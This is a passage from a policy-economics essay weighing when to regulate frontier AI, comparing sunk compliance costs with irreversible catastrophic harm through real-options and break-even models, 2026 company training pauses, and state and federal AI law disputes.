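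Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". A company that had prepared tests solely for Colorado no longer needs them to comply with the state's law. Colorado shows that an AI law can lose much of its content within two years, though Pindyck doubted that governments often repeal environmental policies, and companies that have already complied may defend a rule that burdens newcomers.

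The companies' own pauses tested whether frontier development can stop and restart. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of that kind until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

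The companies still had their chips and staff after the pauses, so they mainly lost time. If the hardware behind the Future Society's €2 billion model lasts five years, leaving all of it idle for two weeks wastes about €15 million of its purchase price. That is ten times the estimated cost of compliance, but less than 1 per cent of the investment. The actual loss for a cluster of that size was probably smaller, because the pauses covered only some kinds of work and the companies could use the chips for other work.

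A short pause is therefore expensive compared with paperwork but leaves nearly all the investment intact. A legal moratorium might be harder to reverse, because a company would have to wait for a regulator or a legislature to lift it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to restart. A longer pause also loses more of the investment, since chips lose value as newer ones arrive. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models with no fixed end, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause of that kind could cost far more than the two-week pause in August.

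### Companies that expect repeal

The recoverable share of compliance costs depends on what companies must buy to meet each duty. It also depends, as Pindyck noted, on how long they expect the duty to last. Suppose a law requires a developer to protect its models for the next ten years. The developer can build a secure facility for $10 million or rent weaker protection for $2 million a year. Congress will decide in two years whether to override the law.

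If the developer is sure that the law will stay in force, it does best to build at once. Renting for two years first costs $3.8 million in today's money, and building after that costs another $9.2 million, for a total of $13 million. But if the law is overridden, a developer that rented never has to build. If the developer thinks the chance of that is above about one in three, renting first is cheaper on average. Renting gives the developer the option value of waiting, which the legislature could also have had by waiting to pass the law.

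If Congress then overrides the law, almost none of the cost turns out to be sunk, and the rule looks easy to reverse. But protection was weaker for two years, which may have been the years the legislature worried about most. Estimating the sunk share afterwards from what companies actually built therefore understates what full compliance would have committed them to. Assuming the companies complied as fully as the legislature hoped would also overstate the protection.

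Developers can prepare for the Illinois audits now or wait to see whether Congress blocks them. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. A developer that expected the bill to pass had good reason to put off preparing for 2028. In November, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Under that version, the Illinois audit requirement would probably survive.

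The question was still open in December. Trahan had not released the full text, and the Democrats, who had won both houses of Congress in November, would not take control until January. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel at which the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to a provision that would override state laws for three years. A three-year override could be more awkward for a developer than a permanent one, because the developer would have to decide whether to keep paying for audit preparations it might need again.

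A legislature can make companies more willing to build lasting defences by convincing them that the law will stay, but it then gives up some of its freedom to change the law. This trade-off matters mainly for security and the auditing industry, which require investment years ahead. Testing, reporting and the audits themselves don't require that commitment, because developers pay for them year by year.

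## What waiting teaches about AI risk, and at what exposure

A legislature benefits from delaying a safety law only if it learns enough, soon enough, to decide better. Pindyck assumes this in his models because learning in them is passive, meaning that the government sees how the harm changes whether or not it has adopted the rule. But a company may have to release an AI model to the public before it can discover that criminals use it for fraud. This is learning by exposure, in which information arrives only because the risky technology is in use.

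"Waiting" also has two opposite meanings in the debate about AI. Economists who model AI usually mean delaying the technology, which requires early regulation. Opponents of AI bills mean delaying the law while the use of AI spreads.

### When a rule stops the learning

In the earlier example, the government would learn in ten years whether the danger was real, and the rule's entire $2 billion cost was sunk. Adopting the rule at once made sense only if the expected loss was at least $161 million a year. Suppose the rule instead costs $80 million a year until repeal. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, paying that forever also has a present value of $2 billion, but none of it is sunk. The threshold falls to $80 million a year, because the government can adopt the rule today and repeal it in year ten if the danger proves imaginary.

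That calculation assumes passive learning. Suppose instead that the rule bans the technology and that only ten years of use would reveal whether the danger is real. A government that adopts the ban never finds out, so it never has grounds to repeal the ban. The threshold goes back up to $161 million, the same as if the whole cost were sunk.

Developers could recover most of the costs that current frontier AI laws add, which weakens the case for postponing those laws. The value of learning about risk from models in use doesn't restore that case, because the laws allow that use to continue and their disclosure requirements cheaply add some information. That value does strengthen the case against a ban or a long moratorium, even one that a legislature could lift at any time.

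The drawback of learning by exposure is that society risks the harm it is trying to learn about. Society can suffer some fraud, learn from it and then tighten the rules. But if the harm is a catastrophe, the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself, as in Narain and Fisher's model. Learning by exposure is then useful only if smaller accidents or near misses come first.

### Slow adoption under passive learning

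Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses, which would come to light at a random date. Sectors using it would then suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some would be unable to switch back, which makes adoption the irreversible step. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after finding that the models harm learning.

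Learning in this model is passive. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

In the worked example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors then can't switch back to the old technology. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more capable and therefore more damaging in a disaster. It also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a few years' delay matters less.

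Under their formulas, no sector should adopt the technology for the first 18 years in the slower case, or for about nine years in the faster one. This is partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so waiting gives up nothing at first. If AI is already better than what it replaces, waiting gives up some benefit from the first day, and adoption should begin earlier.

Learning is also very slow with these numbers. After two years without a disaster, the probability has fallen only from 20 to 18.4 per cent, and after ten years it is still 13 per cent. It is odd that the probability falls even in years when nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption on the grounds that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave experiments with early use to future work.

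In their model, a government can slow adoption by taxing the new technology or by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Either policy reduces output while it lasts, but neither has a sunk cost, so the model includes only one of Pindyck's two irreversibilities, that of harm.

### Learning from users

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models a regulator who decides how much AI use to allow in each of two periods. Use brings a benefit, but if AI turns out to be harmful, the damage exceeds the benefit. The chance of discovering a real harm after the first period equals the share of possible use allowed in that period, so allowing 30 per cent gives a 30 per cent chance of discovery. Gans compares this with "lab learning", his term for Acemoglu and Lensman's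 assumption that the chance of discovery doesn't depend on use.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. The second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would allow AI if the probability of harm was below 25 per cent. The table below shows the model's solutions for the share of use in the first period, at probabilities just below and above that level. The laboratory in the second row detects a real harm half the time.

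| How the regulator learns | 20% chance of harm, reversible use | 20%, irreversible use | 28%, reversible use | 28%, irreversible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | All | All | None | None |
| In a laboratory | All | None | None | None |
| From use | All | 69% | All | 42% |

If use is irreversible and the chance of harm is 20 per cent, a regulator with a good laboratory should wait for its results before allowing any use. A regulator who can learn only from users should allow more than two-thirds of possible use at once. The beliefs, benefits and damage are the same in both cases, and only the source of information differs.

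When the probability of harm is 28 per cent, AI does more harm than good on average, but a regulator who can learn only from use should still allow some use. If the regulator can withdraw the technology later, it should allow full use until the probability of harm reaches about 39 per cent. (The January 2024 draft of the paper gives this limit as 61 per cent because of a sign error in the formula.) The regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period so that it can make a well-informed decision in the second.

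Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and his argument suits these better than a catastrophe. His regulator always reaches the second period and can use what it has learned, so his calculation doesn't apply to an experiment that might kill the people running it. He also assumes that stopping AI means losing only the benefits of using it, so his model has no sunk cost of regulating either.

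Gans is right that laboratories may find only the direct effects of a technology. Testers can check whether a chatbot writes essays for students, but they can't easily see how schools, teachers and students will adapt over several years. A laboratory can more easily test whether a model gives working instructions for a pathogen. A regulator therefore has a stronger reason to wait for laboratory results on biological weapons than on education.

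The model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) also assumes that people learn about harms only through use. Two versions of a technology compete for scientists. If the leading version proves harmful, society can switch to the other or, if research has improved the leading version enough, keep using it despite the harm. Gans finds that the chance of such improvement can justify putting *more* scientists on the leading version, and that making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. But he assumes that the harm is no more than twice the benefit of one successful round of research, so two successes are enough to outweigh it. That assumption would not hold for a catastrophe, which better products could not outweigh.

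Liability has problems of its own. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models developers as more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their algorithms may do. An optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages, so it releases too readily even if the law would hold it liable for all the harm. A company also can't pay for damage beyond its means.

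Guerreiro and colleagues study how a regulator could learn about an algorithm from a few users instead of everyone. The regulator either approves the algorithm immediately or limits it to a trial, whose size the regulator chooses. After the trial, the regulator approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. A larger trial is more likely to produce information but exposes more people to possible harm.

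Suppose that, in a population of a million, a trial of 10,000 people is certain to reveal how harmful an algorithm is, and a trial of 2,500 has a 50% chance of revealing it. The best trial size depends on the expected benefit per person of an informed decision later, divided by the expected net cost of exposing one more person now. If that ratio is 1 in 100, the formula gives a trial of 2,500 people. If the ratio is half as large, the best trial has only 625 people and a 25% chance of revealing how harmful the algorithm is.

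Without regulation, a developer would run too large a trial, because it ignores most of the harm to other people and expects less harm than the regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks "is to ship product and learn". In their model, some exposure can be worth the risk, as he suggests, but the regulator should decide how much.

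The paper assumes that a withdrawn algorithm does no further harm. That is plausible for a chatbot that runs only on the company's servers, but not if someone has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or the company has published them. A trial may also miss harms that come from one user in a million. Red-teaming, the paper's other form of testing, is more useful for those harms. Developers hire experts to look for dangerous behaviour, so they can learn about some risks without exposing the public.

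Nothing in this model is irreversible. Harm from the trial ends with withdrawal, and the regulator can impose or lift its limits without sunk costs. Guerreiro and colleagues mention compliance costs only in their conclusion, where they say these costs could hold back innovation.

### Using a pause to make AI safer

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University models a pause that gives researchers time to learn how to make something less dangerous. In most option models, people wait to find out how dangerous it is.

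A laboratory divides its growing computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard comes from both operating the current model and each step to a stronger one. Safety research lowers the hazard from both sources for every later model. The regulator must choose a rule before it knows how productive that research will be.

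The value of a one-month pause in development, measured as the reduction in total hazard, is approximately

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of operating the current model for another month. The first term is the benefit of learning and the second is the exposure.

Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is about 0.002, so a month's pause is worth about 0.117. By month 16 the value is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

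A twelve-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. But pausing later can be better. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start is obsolete by the end, the best time to begin the pause is month nine. Neither change alone changes the best starting date much.

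Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. He sets the risk limit at about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, and the delay limit at one year for any stage of development, to represent the leading country's advantage over a rival. No rule can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes. If it is 69 per cent as productive, one rule that meets both requires putting all computing power into safety for a year and then following the original development path a year late. That rule leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and customers get no service for two and a half years.

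These results depend on assumptions about how much a pause would reduce the risk, which is itself disputed. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent, and he represented that regime as a year's pause. The model therefore can't show that pausing works, and is more useful for showing how the timing depends on what a pause produces. Gan says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates.

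The cost of regulation in his model is the service that customers go without. It ends when the restriction ends, so nothing is sunk.

None of these models can compare irreversible harm with irreversible compliance costs, because they leave out those costs. This makes restrictions look easier to reverse than they are, and so favours imposing them early. The error is probably small for reporting and testing duties, and larger for rules that require special facilities or a new auditing industry.

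### Two arguments for keeping options open

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for postponing legislation. He compares a regulator to a company deciding whether to invest. A government that passes nothing this year can still act next year, when it may know better where the problems are. He thinks that rushing to keep up with a new technology risks getting the rules wrong.

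Rinehart adds that existing law already applies to AI in the meantime. He points to more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, along with the government's powers to protect consumers and recall products. These make waiting safer, though they were not written with a loss of control over AI in mind. He also concedes that waiting leaves companies uncertain about what the law will be.

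He makes a small error when he says that the total value of a new regulation includes the value of preserving flexibility. Passing the regulation uses up some of that flexibility, so the value of the lost flexibility has to be subtracted, as in Traeger's rule.

More seriously, the essay covers only one of the two irreversibilities. The company in the factory example loses a year's profit by waiting, but a legislature that waits may lose something no later law can restore. Rinehart answers that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That policy is reasonable if enough time passes between detecting a danger and losing the ability to stop it. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed laboratory first exceeds the monthly risk limit in month 13 of 18. A regulator who noticed at once would have five months to act, and three-quarters of the danger would come in the last three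 of those months.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want to avoid heavy regulation for now, but they don't think governments can keep the option to regulate by doing nothing. To regulate well later, a government needs experts, secure ways to handle companies' information, and laws it can adapt quickly. Winter and Bullock expect these to take years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

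In the disaster example, suppose the $2 billion is sunk again and the government will learn in two years whether the danger is real. If it could adopt the rule the day it learned, it should act now only if the expected loss exceeds $560 million a year. But if the legislature would need three more years after that to replace a bill it dropped today, the threshold falls to about $261 million a year. A slow government should therefore act earlier than a fast one, and preparing to adopt a rule quickly strengthens the case for waiting.

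Winter and Bullock propose reporting duties, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security at AI companies, and higher pay and faster hiring for technical staff. They say Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. They also suggest rules that take effect only if a stated condition is met, and legal definitions that an agency can update without a new law.

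They want governments to spend almost unlimited public money on such preparation. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, the remaining 5 per cent would justify it. Like the most literal reading of Weitzman, this argument would justify nearly any measure with a small chance of helping, so it gives no way to choose among them. Their case is stronger without it, because training staff and testing models cost very little compared with the losses at stake.

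Bullock (2026) acknowledges that a libertarian may see this as "giving the government a hammer" and promising that it won't invent reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals provide information rather than coercive power. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

Winter and Bullock would have governments act once it becomes clear that regulation is needed to address an intolerable risk. That standard may be good enough for a harm that builds up gradually. But the need for regulation may never become clear in time to prevent a sudden catastrophe, so the government would have to set the trigger for acting at a point where it was still unsure that regulation was needed. An agency may also see a danger clearly and still lack the legal power to stop it. Rules that take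 effect on a stated condition are therefore the most promising part of their plan, provided that a legislature passes them in advance.

They also oppose blocking state AI laws before Congress has adopted a replacement. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. The ban would have preserved companies' freedom while removing most of the public's options. Rinehart prefers federal action to hurried state laws, but his argument for flexibility counts against a ban that Congress would find hard to reverse.

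### Faster models, slower laws

Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count. By contrast, Gan cites research showing that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it grows sixteenfold during a two-year wait. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. At the same rate, training compute would grow about a thousandfold over those five years.

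Computing power is a rough measure of capability and a rougher one of danger, but these figures show how hard it is to write a law for the models that will exist when it takes effect. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock say this limit was more or less obsolete within months of the bill's passage in 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that figure leaves out earlier experiments and the later training that produced the finished model. Even so, changing the limit would have required a new bill, while an agency could have revised it much faster.

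This supports Rinehart's warning about rules that lock in early guesses. It gives less support to his remedy. If models are still changing as quickly in two years, guessing will be just as hard then, and a legislature that waits for the technology to settle down may wait a long time.

The models also differ on how much a legislature could learn by waiting two years. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, two quiet years would barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the whole dangerous period lasts less than two years. In either case, a legislature would gain little by simply watching. It would gain more if researchers used the time to test AI models and develop safeguards, which depends on money, staff and access to the models.

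One case from 2026 suggests that testing can find important dangers before the public is exposed to them. According to an account quoted by Winter and Bullock, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview identified "thousands" of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a model with similar abilities to the public without warning would probably have been legal, though it could have done significant harm. The law therefore left the decision about release to the developer.

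Companies also acted on safety concerns much faster than legislatures that year. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic needed no new law. Five months after introducing the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors were still working out whether it would override stricter state laws.

It is much harder to show that any incident in 2026 changed public policy. Illinois added independent audits, but Colorado dropped many of its testing requirements and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Those changes went in different directions, and some began as responses to lawsuits or to worries about compliance, so their timing is weak evidence of what legislators had learned. Waiting has option value only if a government changes course when the evidence changes. Given the record of 2026, a legislature has little reason to assume it would change course within months, and the less confident it is of that, the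 weaker its case for waiting.

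## Which irreversibility is larger for frontier AI

The economic models of AI discussed so far omit the sunk cost of regulation, and Pindyck's examples omit the possibility of a catastrophe before the government learns the truth. A short formula can include both. The numbers below illustrate what the answer depends on and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

### A break-even rule

A legislature can pass a safety rule now or wait. AI is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous, a catastrophe strikes during the wait with probability h and causes an irrecoverable loss L. The rule costs K and reduces h by a fraction e. At the end of the wait, everyone learns whether AI is dangerous. If it isn't, a legislature that acted early repeals the rule and recovers a fraction φ of K. If it is, a legislature that waited adopts the rule then, unless the catastrophe has already happened. A dollar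 at the end of the wait is worth d dollars today.

The expected costs are:

Acting now: K − d(1 − p)φK + p·h·(1 − e)·L

Waiting: d·p(1 − h)K + p·h·L

Acting now is therefore better when

p·e·h·L > K × [1 − d(p(1 − h) + (1 − p)φ)]

The left side is the expected loss the rule would prevent during the wait. The right side is the amount the legislature can expect to save on compliance by waiting.

The formula omits losses after the wait. If AI is dangerous, the rule will be in force from then on whether the legislature acts now or waits, so those losses are nearly the same. They differ only if an early rule prevents one catastrophe and another happens later despite the rule. Leaving that case out slightly favours acting now.

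Suppose that p is 0.1, h is 0.01, e is 0.3 and d is 0.95. At a 4 per cent discount rate, that value of d means a wait of about fifteen months. The chance of a catastrophe during the wait is 1 in 1,000, and the rule would prevent three in ten such catastrophes.

| Recoverable share (φ) | Act now if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,020 × K |
| 0.2 | 2,450 × K |
| 0.95 | 310 × K |
| 1 | 170 × K |

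If the whole cost is recoverable, acting early costs little more than fifteen months' interest. The gap between 170 and 3,020 is the option value of not sinking the cost. It is 85.5 cents per dollar of K, because the rule has a 90 per cent chance of proving unnecessary and a dollar saved at the end of the wait is worth 95 cents today.

The gap also depends on whether the legislature learns the truth. If it learned nothing and passed the rule anyway at the end of the wait, the threshold would be 170 times K, even if none of the compliance cost were recoverable. With a 50% chance of learning the truth and a recoverable share of 0.2, the threshold would be about 1,310 times K instead of 2,450. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, two quiet years barely changed the probability of disaster, so assuming that everyone learns the truth in fifteen months overstates the case for waiting.

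The formula also assumes that a legislature can act on the day it learns that AI is dangerous. For a slower legislature, h should include the danger during the extra delay.

### A cheap law and an expensive one

Suppose a transparency and audit law would cost developers and the government $1 billion in total. That is a high figure, since it would cover compliance for several hundred of the largest models at The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million per model. Suppose also that repeal would recover only 20 per cent of the money. The legislature should then pass the law now if the catastrophe would cost more than about $2.5 trillion, which is about 2 per cent of annual world output of roughly $120 trillion.

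A recoverable share of 0.2 is also pessimistic for such a law. At 0.95, which is closer to the earlier estimate for testing and paperwork, the threshold falls to about $310 billion.

Now suppose the legislature considers a restriction on training more capable models. It would remove 80 per cent of the hazard but cost $500 billion, mostly in services that customers would go without. A recoverable share of 0.2 is more reasonable here, since repeal can't restore the services customers have already missed. The restriction is worth adopting now if the loss would exceed about $460 trillion, or almost four years of world output.

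An ordinary disaster would not cause losses as large as that figure, but the end of civilisation would. World output of $120 trillion a year forever would be worth $3,000 trillion today at a 4 per cent discount rate. The restriction is therefore worth adopting if the catastrophe would destroy more than about 15 per cent of that value. If the restriction also stopped the legislature from learning whether AI is dangerous, the legislature would have no grounds to repeal it, and the threshold would rise to about $570 trillion.

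Irreversible harm matters more than sunk costs for the audit law, unless the danger is very small. For the restriction, which matters more depends on the kind of catastrophe the legislature has in mind. Rinehart's case for waiting is much stronger against the restriction than against the audit law.

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider break-even analysis and the precautionary principle alongside the real-options approach. They conclude that, because AI may do "near-existential" harm, policymakers should err on the side of caution but stay flexible and willing to reopen their decisions. They also propose a standard metric for regulatory risk, an idea borrowed from environmental regulation.

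The audit law is cheap and easy to repeal, so caution and flexibility both favour it. For the restriction, caution favours acting now, but flexibility may favour waiting. Break-even analysis is most useful for the restriction, because it at least shows how large the danger would have to be to justify acting now.

### Weak estimates of the risk

Few published estimates of AI risk fit the formula, which requires the probability of a catastrophe during a specific waiting period. People often give a single probability with no dates.

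The AI Futures Project does give a period for its estimate, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development. It also proposes limiting the risk that each company may impose, for example to 1 per cent a month. Gan explains that monthly hazards add up, and that a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 per cent a month therefore gives about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe in a year and 14 per cent in fifteen months. The fifteen-month figure is 140 times the 1 in 1,000 in the illustration, and it comes from a proposed limit on the risk from one company.

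These figures are judgements about an event that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record. Other recent papers don't provide firmer estimates. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) runs his calculations with seven starting levels of risk between 1 and 99 per cent. In one version he treats all seven as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. He chose the values to cover the range of possibilities, and a different list would have given a different average.

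The table below changes one assumption at a time. The last row treats the danger as certain and uses the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent as the chance that it strikes during the wait.

| Assumption | Audit law ($1 billion): act now if the loss exceeds | Restriction ($500 billion): act now if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.5 trillion | $460 trillion |
| 1% chance that AI is dangerous | $27 trillion | $5,000 trillion |
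| 50% chance that AI is dangerous | $290 billion | $54 trillion |
| 0.1% chance that the danger strikes during the wait | $24 trillion | $4,600 trillion |
| 10% chance that the danger strikes during the wait | $250 billion | $46 trillion |
| Rule one-tenth as effective | $24 trillion | $4,600 trillion |
| 75% chance of catastrophe | $3.4 billion | $640 billion |

The audit law passes in every row if the catastrophe would cost at least a quarter of one year's world output. Only a combination of several unfavourable assumptions changes that. For example, if AI has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, a dangerous AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe during the wait, and the law removes only 3 per cent of that risk, the catastrophe would have to cost about $2,700 trillion for the law to pass.

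The restriction is much more sensitive, with a threshold that ranges from little more than its own cost to $5,000 trillion, which is more than the value of all future output in the earlier calculation. But output measures only part of what people would lose. If each life counted for $1 million, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive would be a loss of $8,200 trillion, and the restriction would pass in every row. A legislature can therefore reach either answer, depending on which risk estimate it chooses and how it values human life. Nobody can verify the risk estimates, and people have always disagreed about how to value life.

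### Probabilities that nobody knows

One objection is that the probabilities are invented, so the calculation only looks precise. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) considers cases in which people can describe the possible outcomes but have no basis for giving them probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from risk in 1921. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has grounds for an answer.

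Many economists reply that people reveal probabilities through their choices, even if they can't state them. Sunstein answers that his Labradors also make choices about traffic and strangers that imply probabilities, but can still be uncertain about the real odds. He also rejects the idea that people who know nothing should treat all probabilities as equally likely. That assumption is arbitrary, and Bostrom's average of 50 per cent has the same problem.

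Uncertainty makes it hard even to judge whether to wait. Until 2023, official guidance for US agencies was to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, with the warning that delay has costs too. Ideally, an agency would compare those costs with the benefits of waiting, but as Sunstein points out, the lack of information that makes waiting attractive will probably also prevent that comparison.

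He still thinks break-even analysis works when people can put limits on what they don't know. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits could be anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion, an agency should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

The same reasoning works for AI if we solve the formula for the smallest probability that would justify acting. Suppose the catastrophe would cost one year's world output. With the other assumptions unchanged, the audit law is worth passing now if the chance of that catastrophe during the wait is above about 1 in 50,000, and the restriction is worth passing now if it is above about 1 in 260. Someone who can only put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 therefore knows enough to support the audit law, but not to decide on the restriction.

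Sunstein says that break-even analysis fails when someone cannot set any limits. He thinks such cases are rare in regulation, though he adds that we are living with some of them. But a legislator who rejects the audit law on these numbers is also relying on a probability. She has to believe that the chance is below 1 in 50,000, and having no idea what the chance is does not support that belief.

### Very small chances of very large losses

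A threshold as low as 1 in 50,000 is open to the opposite objection. If there is no limit on the size of the assumed loss, the formula can be used to justify almost any rule, however unlikely the danger. Weitzman's critics made the same point about fat tails, and Martin and Pindyck showed that society may be unable to afford every precaution that looks worthwhile on its own.

This objection is strong against the restriction, which is justified under the original numbers only if it would prevent a loss of at least $460 trillion. It is much weaker against the audit law, which is justified if the loss would be about as large as the world might suffer in a recession. A large cyberattack or an engineered disease outbreak could do that much damage without threatening human survival. A legislature can therefore support the audit law even if it refuses to count losses above, say, one year's world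 output.

Some philosophers would decide without probabilities, using the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein traces its use in regulation to John Rawls, who thought it reasonable when three conditions hold: people can't assign probabilities, they care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner bases a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and adds that the threat must be realistic.

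Sunstein's main concern is the second condition, because people do care about what they would give up. He writes that eliminating AI's worst outcomes would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Maximin can also lead to silly decisions, such as banning a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits because it might instead lose $10 million.

Maximin has another problem when a law removes only part of a hazard. It compares worst outcomes and ignores their probabilities. The worst outcome with the audit law is a catastrophe plus the loss of $1 billion, which is worse than the same catastrophe without the law. Taken literally, maximin therefore ranks doing nothing above a law that would prevent three catastrophes in ten. It would rank the law higher only if the law eliminated the danger completely.

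Sunstein prefers to ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. Regulators can sometimes answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. For frontier AI, the worst outcome is far worse than the others. Guarding against it with an audit law costs little, but a restriction may cost a great deal.

### Lives lost by delaying AI

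The losses caused by regulation can also be permanent. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time does not run backwards. He distinguishes two meanings that are more useful, one concerning the value of staying flexible and the other the loss of something distinctive or unique. An abstract of his article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* recommends paying for an option to prevent irreversible harm later, but warns that "irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of social problems".

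If regulation delays AI, the permanent losses could include people who die before a cure arrives. Bostrom makes the most ambitious version of this argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then increases average remaining life if

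(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would allow a risk of no more than 33 per cent.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait, since delay can make the launch safer. In his model, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. At higher risks, the best delay is typically a few years. It is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. The best delay is also longer if people discount the future at 3 per cent a year or are reluctant to gamble the life they have for a much longer one.

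Under many of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause, when they could study the finished system. Bostrom also models tests that reveal how risky the system is. With these tests, the best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

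In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for speeding up AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour speed in many cases, but he also wants a pause and thinks testing is valuable. His argument counts much more against a long ban than against an audit law.

The biggest limitation of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it considers only people already alive. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. In the forum version of the paper, he explains that he set that analysis aside and left out other important factors. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered.

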